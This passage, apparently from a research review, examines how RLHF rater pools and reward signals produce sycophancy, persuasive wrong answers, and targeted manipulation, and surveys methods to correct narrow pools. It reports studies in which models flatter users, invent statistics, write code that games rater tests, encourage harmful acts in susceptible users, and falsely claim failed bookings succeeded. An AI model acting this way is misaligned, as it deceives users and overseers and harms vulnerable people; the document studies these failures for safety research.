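Sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests, has attracted far more research. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five assistants they tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to have written it. When users questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake 98% of the time. Llama 2's accuracy fell by as much as 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

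To see whether raters had encouraged models to agree with users, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of outputs from Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness comparisons. GPT-4 described each pair using 23 features, such as which output was more truthful or more assertive. A regression on those features predicted the raters' choices with 71.3% accuracy, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's views was one of the most predictive features. But no single feature changed an output's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and the raters also rewarded truthfulness.

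For each of 266 misconceptions, Sharma and colleagues also showed five crowdworkers a convincing defence of it alongside a correction that explained the mistake. The crowdworkers, who had no internet access, usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. None of them was the user who supposedly held the false belief, so flattery can't fully explain their mistakes. Combining more people's votes, as the researchers suggest, would help only where most people recognise the error.

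Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but using the same reward model to choose the best of several outputs reduced others. The model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so pretraining or fine-tuning on example answers must have contributed.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how training can push in either direction. Suppose a user states a false belief, and a share $p$ of the starting model's outputs agree with it. Let $m_1$ be the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the agreeing outputs, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the weight on the KL penalty, and let $m_0$ be the same average over the correcting outputs. The optimal policy then agrees with probability

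$$\frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}.$$

Training increases sycophancy on that prompt exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. If 30% of outputs agree at the start, and every agreeing output scores 0.2 points higher than every correcting one, training with $\beta = 0.1$ raises that share to 76%.

Because these are averages of exponentials, a few outputs with very high scores can decide the result. Suppose instead that correcting outputs all score 0, while 99% of agreeing outputs score −0.1 and the other 1% score 1. Agreement now has the lower average reward. Training with $\beta = 1$ reduces the share of agreeing outputs from 30% to 28%, but training with $\beta = 0.1$ raises it to 99%. A developer who tested only lightly trained versions would conclude that training was reducing the problem.

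Reward scores depend on how strongly raters prefer one kind of output, as well as how often. If nine of ten agreeing outputs each beat a correcting output in 60% of comparisons, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1%, agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall. Yet the agreeing outputs' average reward is slightly lower than the correcting output's, because the Bradley–Terry model converts the 1% win rate into a very low score.

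Shapira and colleagues then measured how often real reward models score agreement above correction. They took many factual questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, and had a model write 64 answers to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several outputs made the model more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the others, as the theory predicts.

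Whether the rater pool matters depends on why raters favour agreement. They may find it kinder, in which case almost any pool would reward it. They may also share the user's mistake, and then a pool with different beliefs would give different ratings. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person certainly shares the user's beliefs.

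The closest thing to a comparison of rater pools is *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, most of them at Meta, used an AI grader to measure how strongly each output endorsed the user's claims, then checked whether raters in three datasets had chosen the more agreeable output.

| | Anthropic's 2022 comparisons | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
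|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose | Crowdworkers | Visitors to a public website | Raters in five countries |
| Chosen output was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Difference between more and less (points) | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Same difference when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

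Raters in Community Alignment's five-country pool showed almost no preference for agreement, and they slightly favoured disagreement when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Part of the contrast with the first two datasets comes from ties, where both outputs were equally agreeable. Among pairs that differed in agreeableness, raters chose the more agreeable output about 59% of the time in each of the first two datasets and 52% in Community Alignment.

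This is encouraging for anyone who wants broader rater pools, but the datasets also differ in prompts, models and instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Community Alignment's format may have led people to think more about values, while Chatbot Arena's visitors picked what they liked. To isolate the effect of the raters, an experiment would need to give both groups of raters the same outputs and instructions.

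Much of the agreement that raters rewarded was appropriate. When users made valid factual claims, the difference was about 14 points in both Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena. A reward model trained mostly on prompts from users who are right may learn to reward agreement in general, just as InstructGPT may have accepted false premises because its training data contained too few of them. In that case, adding prompts from mistaken users could help as much as adding raters.

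Sycophancy can also arise without human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on scores from an AI judge. Rubrics that emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness produced about three percentage points more inappropriate agreement than rubrics that played them down. Putting a matching user profile before the question, with no further training, added about seven points on average across 14 models.

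### Convincing people without being right

A rater can also reward a wrong answer because it looks right. Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes this more common. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and to argue for its choice. They also trained a programming model of the same size on difficult algorithmic problems. Both tasks had known solutions, so the researchers could check whether people judged the answers correctly.

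For the reading questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on the judgments of people who had assessed similar arguments without a time limit, and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. There were too few human ratings for programming, so they simulated raters. People in a pilot study had typically written two or three simple tests for each program, so any program that passed the two easiest available tests earned the reward.

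Thirty-five people hired through Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, then had three minutes to judge each reading answer. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
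| Change in how often raters approved (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Raters' error rate before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Raters' error rate after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs that raters accepted, after | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, raters judged its answers less accurately than chance. It had learned to invent statistics and to argue consistently for wrong answers, whereas the earlier version had often contradicted itself. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and made fewer of the obvious mistakes people look for. One of its wrong programs passed every test that raters wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests.

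Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the people judging the two reading models and for 90% of those judging programs, so a few easily misled recruits can't explain the results. Lack of effort can't explain them either, because people spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF. When the researchers used actual correctness as the training reward, the resulting models misled people far less.

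The study by Wen and colleagues is the best evidence that a model can exploit a weakness most people share. It also exposes a flaw in using held-out raters as a test, because the people who judged the reading answers had not supplied the training ratings, yet their approval rose while accuracy did not. The study did not vary the raters' expertise or test whether people with unlimited time would have caught the errors. Giving the original raters more time was not enough on its own, since the task-specific reward model had learned from untimed judgements.

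### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it believed that an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

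A modest change in the weights of the reward signals can make a flattering answer score higher than an honest one. Suppose the flattering answer scores one point lower on the main signal and two points higher on users' votes. If votes make up 20% of the total reward, the honest answer scores 0.4 points higher overall. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the sycophancy. The update did well on standard evaluations, but none of those OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

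Self-selection among the voters may have contributed to the sycophancy, but the A/B test points to a more general problem. It also drew on usage patterns, which don't depend on who presses a button, and the results were still favourable. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. People may enjoy flattery at first and regret it later, so even a representative sample of users could reward it if they voted just after each reply. Cox reports that plaintiffs in several lawsuits partly blame GPT-4o's sycophancy for suicides. Votes cast seconds after a reply could hardly have captured that kind of harm.

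The expert testers were far less representative than the users but came closer to the right answer. They knew how OpenAI wanted the model to behave and had spent a long time with it. OpenAI published no figures on how much more sycophantic the model became and no test of the vote signal on its own, so we can't say how much of the change the votes caused.

### Tuning to leaderboard voters

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks models by the votes of visitors, who enter a prompt, read two anonymous answers and pick one. A high rank is good publicity, which gives developers a reason to aim for what these visitors like. In April 2025, Meta promoted its new Llama 4 Maverick with a high LMArena score. The score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version Meta had released for download. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer, and the released version later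 ranked much lower.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) counted 43 unreleased Meta models in LMArena's data, 27 on the overall leaderboard and another 16 on the image leaderboard. A developer that tests many versions can keep the one voters like best. This is best-of-$n$ sampling, except that the developer selects among whole models instead of single outputs and uses real voters instead of a reward model.

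Some of the resulting gain is luck. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good versions, and chance moves each one's measured score by about 10 points in either direction. The version with the highest score will appear about 20 points better than it is. Any remaining gain is real, but it only shows that LMArena's visitors prefer that version.

Those preferences may be a poor guide to what serves other people. Chatbot Arena was the dataset in which voters most clearly favoured endorsing users' invalid moral claims, and when Wen and colleagues trained their model on a reward learned from the site's votes, it became more persuasive but no more accurate. Neither finding concerns Llama 4. The drop in rank shows that the two versions of Maverick differed in ways that mattered to LMArena's visitors. Showing that the site's narrow audience was at fault would require evidence that a broader group of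 people did not share its preference for the experimental version.

### Treating a susceptible minority differently

In all these cases, the model learned a general habit. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that a model can also learn to behave badly towards only some people. They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B, which had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from simulated users.

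In one setting, the model acted as a therapist to simulated users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs again. Most users rewarded sound advice, but a small group, described in the prompts as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement. Even when this group made up 2% of users, the model learned to recognise its members and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The same happened when cues other than gullibility distinguished the group.

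A model can learn to give harmful replies to the 2% of users who are susceptible to them, even if the other 98% would penalise those replies. Suppose a harmful reply earns +1 from a susceptible user and −1 from anyone else. If the model had to treat everyone alike, the reply would earn an average of −0.96 and training would eliminate it. But RLHF optimises the output for each prompt separately, and here the prompt shows what kind of user is writing. The harmful reply therefore earns +1 on the susceptible users' prompts, which the other users never see.

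Average ratings can improve while this happens. Suppose 80% of ordinary users approve of the model's replies throughout, while approval among the susceptible 2% rises from 50% to 95% as the model learns to encourage them. Overall approval then rises from 79.4% to 80.3%. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none from the susceptible group. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no differently from the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, presumably because the test prompts lacked the cues that triggered the behaviour.

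Adding ratings from ordinary people would not necessarily help. When every user in the therapy setting was susceptible, Williams and colleagues mixed in general safety data, including Anthropic's 2022 comparisons. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the added data made up 75% of the training set. Ratings of other conversations don't penalise the model's harmful replies in these ones. To help, a broader pool of raters would have to rate the susceptible users' own conversations.

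In the same experiments, the model learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed. None of them could see the error, so any user might have approved of this harmful behaviour, not only a susceptible minority.

All of these users were simulated, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic. Hired raters are also harder to exploit individually, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its output. This is less true when raters hold the conversations themselves, as Anthropic's did in 2022, or when a chatbot stores information about its users.

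### Which cases depend on who the raters were

| Case | How strongly it implicates the make-up of the pool | Main other cause |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice to a susceptible minority | Strongly, but only in simulation | Users rate only their own conversations |
| Tuning to LMArena voters | Plausibly; no comparison with other people | Luck when choosing among many versions |
| Sycophancy | Partly; three datasets differ | Most people like agreement or miss errors |
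| The GPT-4o update | Partly | Immediate votes don't measure later regret |
| Longer answers | Weakly | The reward model exaggerates a slight preference |
| Confident style hiding errors | Weakly | Raters lack the knowledge or time to check facts |
| Persuasive wrong answers | Hardly at all | Most raters had too little time or expertise |
| Hedging in InstructGPT | Not at all | OpenAI's instructions |

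The cases near the top involve users or website visitors who chose to take part. None of the eight cases shows that the age, nationality or education of hired raters caused the behaviour. For the cases near the bottom, the evidence supports better instructions, expert help and automatic checks more than wider recruitment.

However, this list probably understates how much the rater pool matters. Researchers can prove that raters accepted a wrong answer by comparing it with the right one. They have no correct answer to compare against when a model is too blunt for older people or too American for readers in Bangladesh, so they find these faults only if somebody asks the people whom the pool left out.

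## Ways to correct for a narrow pool, and what each costs

The most direct correction is to recruit different raters, which is also the only way to add opinions that nobody in the existing pool holds.

### Recruiting more widely

Community Alignment, the five-country dataset whose raters showed almost no preference for agreeable answers, is a large public attempt to do this. Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected it at Meta and describe the process in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026). Across the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 3,603 raters made 233,319 choices, each between four outputs. Two-thirds of the choices were in languages other than English.

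That is about 65 choices per rater. If every rater did the same amount of work, and two choices by the same rater have the correlation of 0.05 assumed earlier, the dataset is equivalent to about 56,000 independent choices. Forty raters could supply the equivalent of at most 800, however many choices they made.

Meta paid between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on the rater's country and education, and also paid for training, attention tests and human audits. All the raters still came through a data-labelling platform, and only 2,215 of them belong to the subsets that Meta balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

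Pay affects who takes part. In *Who is the public?* (2026), Dai points out that a typical academic study offers up to $10 an hour, below the minimum wage in 30 US states, and that researchers don't know how this changes their samples.

### Giving raters something to disagree about

A varied pool of raters achieves little if the outputs they compare are all alike. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some raters would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model writes four secular answers, the religious raters can only pick the best of those, and the reward model can't learn from their choice that they wanted an answer that draws on faith.

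Zhang and colleagues found that this happens with ordinary requests. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations. Most tested one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from valuing security to valuing self-expression. The polling company YouGov showed 20 of the prompts to each of 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. For each prompt, people chose among two opposed answers, a balanced answer, and a model's default answer.

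People's average choices were spread across both dimensions. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their averages fell in the secular, self-expressive corner, which held only 41% of the people.

Some of the spread among people is probably noise. Each person saw only about seven prompts per dimension, so someone who picked at random from the three prepared answers would typically average between 0.35 and 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. This noise doesn't explain why the models were all on one side. Making the models' word choices more random didn't reliably help either. Only 15% of sets of four answers sampled independently from one model contained a traditional answer, and 30% contained one that emphasised security.

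The remedy is to have the model write all four answers together and tell it that they should "represent diverse values". Zhang and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. This raised the two figures to 60% and 53%.

To test whether this helps training, they had GPT-4o choose the answers to PRISM's prompts that best expressed a given value, such as traditionalism, and then trained Llama models on those choices. When the answers were sampled independently, even from 21 different models, the fine-tuned models expressed the value better than the originals only about as often as chance. When a single model wrote the answers together, the fine-tuned models did better roughly 70% to 90% of the time.

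GPT-4o both labelled the training data and judged the results, so the experiment shows that varied outputs make a preference learnable, but not that people liked the trained models better. The technique adds almost no expense, since it needs only a different prompt. It does carry one theoretical risk, because Gölz and colleagues proved that RLHF's worst-case loss has no limit when a developer deliberately pairs certain kinds of output, as this sampling does. Their proof concerns an extreme case, and it is unclear whether anything like it happens in practice.

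### Reweighting the raters a developer already has

If recruiting again is too expensive, a developer can give more weight to raters from under-represented groups. Each rater's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool.

Suppose a group makes up 40% of the population but only 5% of a 40-person pool, which is two people. Each of them gets a weight of $0.40/0.05 = 8$, and each of the other 38 gets $0.60/0.95$, or about 0.63. The two now supply 20% of the total weight each. By the formula used earlier for unequal workloads, the effective number of raters is

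$$\frac{1}{2(0.20)^2 + 38(0.0158)^2} \approx 11.$$

Reweighting therefore removes the error caused by the pool's unrepresentative mix of groups but increases the error due to chance. Suppose individual raters' rates of choosing cautious answers typically differ from their group's average by 11 percentage points, as in the earlier example, and each rater has given enough labels to make other noise negligible. Chance then moves the pool's estimate by about 1.8 points before reweighting and about 3.3 points after.

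| Difference between the two groups' rates (points) | Bias without weights | Typical total error without weights | Typical total error with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| 30 | 10.5 | 10.6 | 3.3 |

In this pool, reweighting reduces the typical error only if the groups differ by more than about eight points. It is therefore worth doing for questions about religion or politics, but probably harmful for judging whether a recipe lists its ingredients. Developers can limit the largest weights, which reduces noise but leaves some of the bias.

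Reweighting also assumes that the two people resemble the rest of their group. If both are graduates who work online, giving them eight times the weight amplifies the views of graduates who work online. Reweighting also can't represent a group that is missing from the pool, as people over 65 were from InstructGPT's survey respondents.

### Drawing a panel by lottery

Citizens' assemblies often choose their members by sortition, a lottery among volunteers that must produce a group resembling the public. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) applied sortition to the raters in PRISM, with quotas to match US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The largest panel that could meet all seven sets of quotas, within a 10% margin, had 145 of the 1,394 available raters, which left out about 90% of the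 pool.

Many different panels of 145 satisfy the quotas. The lottery assigns a probability to each, in a way that makes the least likely rater's chance of selection as high as possible. From this, Sana and colleagues derived two methods. The "hard panel" draws one panel and trains only on its members' comparisons. The "soft panel" trains on everyone's comparisons, but weights each rater $i$ by the probability $\pi_i$ of being drawn:

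$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{145}\sum_i \pi_i L_i,$$

where $L_i$ is the average loss on that rater's comparisons. This equals the average hard-panel loss over all the panels the lottery could draw.

They used DPO to train Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on four versions of the data, including PRISM's own US-representative subset. They tested the models against a 75-clause "constitution", a list of principles for AI behaviour from a panel of about 1,000 US adults. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each clause and ranked the models' answers by how well they fitted that clause. First place earned four points and last place none.

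| Training data for the 8B model | Raters | Comparisons | Approximate uses of each comparison | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.46 |
| US-representative subset | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| All of PRISM, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| No fine-tuning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.49 |

The order was the same at all three sizes. Living in the United States can't explain why the hard panel came first, since only 56 of its 145 raters were based there and it still beat the US-representative subset in 57.6% of pairings. That subset may have come second because the constitution came from Americans.

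The hard panel also matched US demographics, but it is doubtful that this mattered more than where its members lived. The soft panel has the same demographic target and expected loss, yet it beat the unweighted pool only 52% of the time. Even that small gain may have another cause, because the soft panel also equalised the influence of raters who had supplied different numbers of comparisons.

The two best training sets are also both small. Sana and colleagues trained every model for the same number of steps, so each comparison in these sets was used many more times. The ranking follows the amount of repetition, except for the narrow gap between the soft panel and the full pool. Sana and colleagues retrained the top two for fewer steps, so that their parameters changed by about as much as the others' did, and the order stayed the same. But by a rough calculation, those shorter runs still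 used each comparison about 13 and 7 times.

The published results don't include a comparison with a random panel of 145 raters, trained in the same way, which would separate the effect of the quotas from that of a small, repeated dataset. The results also come from a single draw of the lottery, so their narrow confidence intervals don't account for chance differences in who was selected. The experiment shows that sortition is practical, but it is weak evidence that sortition makes models better.

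### Serving the worst-off group

Recruiting, reweighting and sortition all change whose choices are averaged. Other methods don't average choices, and some of them aim to spread satisfaction more evenly. Of those described here, only the one that predicts the variance of rewards has been tested directly for whether it reduces reward hacking.

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains a separate reward model for each group and then optimises the policy for whichever group is worst off:

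$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u}\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big\}.$$

Here $r_u$ is the reward model for group $u$. Suppose output 1 has a reward of 1 for group A and 0 for group B, while output 2 has a reward of 0 for A and 3 for B. Without a KL penalty, the best policy produces output 1 in 75% of cases, which gives each group an average reward of 0.75.

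MaxMin gives an average of 0.75 whatever the groups' sizes. If A is 60% of the population, always producing output 2 would give a higher average of 1.2. If A is 99%, always producing output 1 would give 0.99. Protecting the worst-off group can therefore leave everyone else much worse off. How the groups are defined also matters a lot, because a developer who splits off a tiny group gives it as much protection as a large one.

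Comparing scores between groups also requires information that raters' choices don't contain. Adding a constant to all of a group's scores leaves its choices unchanged, but it can change which group appears worst off. In the example, adding one point to each of B's scores would lead MaxMin to produce output 1 every time, even though B would still prefer output 2. Developers need a further assumption to set each group's zero point.

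A small group also supplies little data for training its own reward model. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated an experiment from the MaxMin paper in which a simulated majority wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted short ones. The minority did roughly as well as the majority only when it supplied about 20% of the data.

SharedRep, an alternative to MaxMin, assumes that groups share many standards. It learns a common set of features from everyone's comparisons, then estimates how much weight each group puts on each feature. Two groups might both value correct arithmetic, for example, while one cares more about brevity. The bound on the error in a group's rewards shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, counting only the group's own in MaxMin but everyone's in SharedRep. For a group that supplies 1% of the data, SharedRep's bound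 could therefore be ten times smaller, although the group's weights still have to be estimated from its own choices.

Mukherjee and colleagues compared the two methods on film reviews and school mathematics, where the simulated minority mainly wanted answers that used guiding questions. The table gives the minority's average score.

| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
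|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| MaxMin with the true rewards | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Sharing features helped most when the minority was small. In mathematics, separate reward models did better once the minority supplied 15% of the data, presumably because sharing features obscured real differences. The mathematics results are erratic, though, since MaxMin did worse with 5% than with 1%.

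These tests measure whether the minority fared better, not whether either method delays overoptimisation. MaxMin might even make it happen sooner. Gao and colleagues' simulated reward models were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A group that supplied 1% of Anthropic's 160,000 published comparisons would have only 1,600.

### Several reward models that disagree as people do

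A developer may not know which groups its raters belong to, or may not want to sort people into groups. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) propose a small set of reward models whose disagreements match those of the raters. If 70% of raters prefer output A to output B, then reward models carrying 70% of the total weight should score A higher. The ensembles described earlier instead average several estimates of the same reward to cancel their errors.

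The set is calibrated to within $\varepsilon$ if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p - p^{*})^2\big] \le \varepsilon,$$

where $p^{*}$ is the share of raters who prefer the first output in a pair and $\hat p$ is the weighted share of reward models that do. Halpern and colleagues proved that the number of reward models needed grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, however many raters there are. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, so they add one reward model at a time and train each to correct the remaining error.

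On four datasets, two to four reward models usually matched the raters' disagreements better than any single reward model that always picks one output, and improvement tailed off at about six. This single-model baseline is fairly weak. A model that always picks A is wrong by 30 percentage points on the 70–30 pair, but an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can represent the same split by scoring A 0.85 points higher. The advantage of separate reward models comes later, when optimisation would turn that difference in score into a policy that almost always produces A.

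The method needs several raters for each comparison. The human-rated datasets averaged between 3.5 and 7.6 raters per comparison, while most of InstructGPT's comparisons had one. On a fixed budget, using four raters per comparison instead of one means collecting a quarter as many comparisons. The developer must also train and run several policies.

How much anyone gains depends on how the developer uses those policies. Suppose 70% of users want A, 30% want B, and the system picks a policy at random according to its weight. Everyone then gets A 70% of the time. The minority gets what it wants 30% of the time instead of never, but the majority's rate falls from 100% to 70%. The share of all users who get what they want falls from 70% to 58%. Letting users choose a policy would avoid this loss. Showing several answers side by side might too, but users would have more to read. Halpern and colleagues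 did not test any of these options for reward hacking.

### Penalising outputs that divide people

Another option is to keep one reward model but have it predict how much people's opinions of an output vary, as in the earlier experiment with jailbreak prompts. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) identify a flaw in the version that predicts an average and a standard deviation. Doubling all the averages and standard deviations leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine how large the disagreement is.

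They add two coarse labels for each output, which record whether it is better than a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the probabilities of passing each threshold, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the corresponding points on the standard normal distribution, then the standard deviation $s$ and the average $r$ are

$$s = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1.$$

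Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and an output passes the first 84% of the time and the second 50% of the time. Its average and standard deviation are both 1. If it passed the first only 69% of the time, its average would still be 1, but its standard deviation would be 2.

Fang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy against several reward models and scored its outputs with a separate, larger reward model. Quality soon fell when the reward came from a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority votes, or from the version that predicts variance without thresholds, but it remained stable with the thresholds. When they instead used the reward model to pick the best of several outputs, scoring each output near the bottom of its predicted range also gave better results than using the average.

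This is direct evidence of less reward hacking, but the cause is uncertain. The threshold labels came from an external reward model or from DeepSeek's language models, which gave the new method information that the others lacked. Fang and colleagues don't report the same rapid decline for the Bradley–Terry model trained on the actual split of votes, so part of the benefit may come from not reducing a 7–3 vote to a win.

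The final scores also came from a reward model rather than from people outside the pool. This method, like others that discount the reward where raters disagree, misses errors that all the raters share.

### Personalised rewards

If people want different things, a model could learn each person's preferences separately. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), Gârbacea argues that averaging preferences produces a model for a typical user who doesn't exist. Some people want technical detail and others want an analogy, and neither preference is a mistake. Gârbacea calls personalisation a Pareto improvement, meaning it helps people with unusual preferences without harming anyone else.

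That holds only if the system estimates each person's preferences well, and Raj's method needed about five ratings per person to beat a pooled model. Gârbacea cites gains of 15% to 30% on LaMP, but that benchmark tests whether outputs match what a particular person wrote or chose in the past, which isn't the same as serving that person well.

Gârbacea also argues that averaging inconsistent ratings creates accidental patterns that policies can exploit, so personal rewards should reduce reward hacking. This is plausible, but Gârbacea offers no measurement of it. Personalisation also creates an opposite danger, because the user becomes the only rater of their own conversations and nobody else's judgement can correct a reward for flattery.

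Suppose a reward model has a shared part, which scores correcting a user's false belief 0.2 points above agreeing with it, and a personal part, which adds 0.5 points for agreeing because this user has always liked agreement. If the starting model corrects and agrees equally often and $\beta = 0.1$, the shared part alone would lead the policy to correct the user about seven times as often as it agrees. With the personal part included, it would agree about 20 times as often as it corrects.

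Earlier evidence supports this concern. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests, placing a matching user profile before a question increased inappropriate agreement. Williams and colleagues' simulated chatbot learned to encourage only the users who rewarded it for doing so. Neither study used personalised reward models, but both gave the model information about who was asking.

Gârbacea acknowledges the risks of filter bubbles, values becoming fixed, and psychological manipulation, and proposes personalising only within universal safety limits. To prevent flattery, those limits would have to cover accuracy as well as dangerous content. A developer could let personal ratings affect length, formality and technical depth, but never whether a claim counts as true. This boundary is hard to draw because a reassuring tone can mislead someone without stating anything false.

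### Replacing raters with principles and AI judges

A developer can also replace most raters with a language model. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, people write a list of principles, a model judges which outputs fit them better, and training uses those judgements instead of human comparisons. Each principle can apply to any number of outputs, so a developer can afford to consult many more people about the principles than it could pay to rate outputs.

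An AI judge's decisions still depend on what people wrote in its principles and how the judging model interprets them. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) gives the example of a rule that a model should "generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum", which different judges could apply in very different ways. OpenAI had built an AI judge to apply its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and warned that earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced how the judge interpreted the rules. An AI judge can therefore carry forward the views of an earlier rater pool, along with whatever its base model absorbed in pretraining.

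In the studies described here, AI judges show small biases. Sana and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rank five answers, shuffling their order each time. Without position bias, the answer in each position would rank first 20% of the time, but the actual rates ranged from 17.9% to 22.4%. Longer answers won 53.7% of pairings, though some of them may have been better.

Even a preference that small matters if the judgements become a training reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 53.7% win rate means the longer answer's reward is about 0.15 points higher. With $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that initially produced the longer and shorter answers equally often would end up producing the longer one more than four times as often as the shorter one.

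The judge's five rankings of the same answers mostly agreed, but this doesn't show they were accurate, because a judge with a fixed bias will repeat it every time. A million comparisons by one AI judge are closer to a million by one human rater than to one each from a million people. Accuracy also depends on the question. When Zhang and colleagues checked GPT-4o against hand-labelled PRISM comparisons, it correctly identified the more secular or traditional answer 85.8% of the time, but was correct only 78.3% of the time on the dimension running from security to self-expression.

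Some researchers have tried to use one model to estimate how much a population would disagree. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 70B judge each training comparison ten times with some randomness. They trained the reward model to put a wider gap between the two responses' scores when the ten judgements were nearly unanimous. On 106 test pairs with more than one reasonable answer, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and human estimates of public opinion rose from 0.57 to 0.63. The correlation hardly changed on the 44 pairs with a single correct answer.

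The test was so small that the gain could be luck. Only three people supplied the human estimates. They guessed how ten others would vote, and such guesses vary from person to person. Ten random answers from one model are also more like repeated answers from one hesitant person than answers from ten people with settled, different views. Padmakumar and colleagues warn that artificial judgements may misrepresent populations, and recommend the method when collecting new ratings would be too expensive.

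### Asking the public to write the rules

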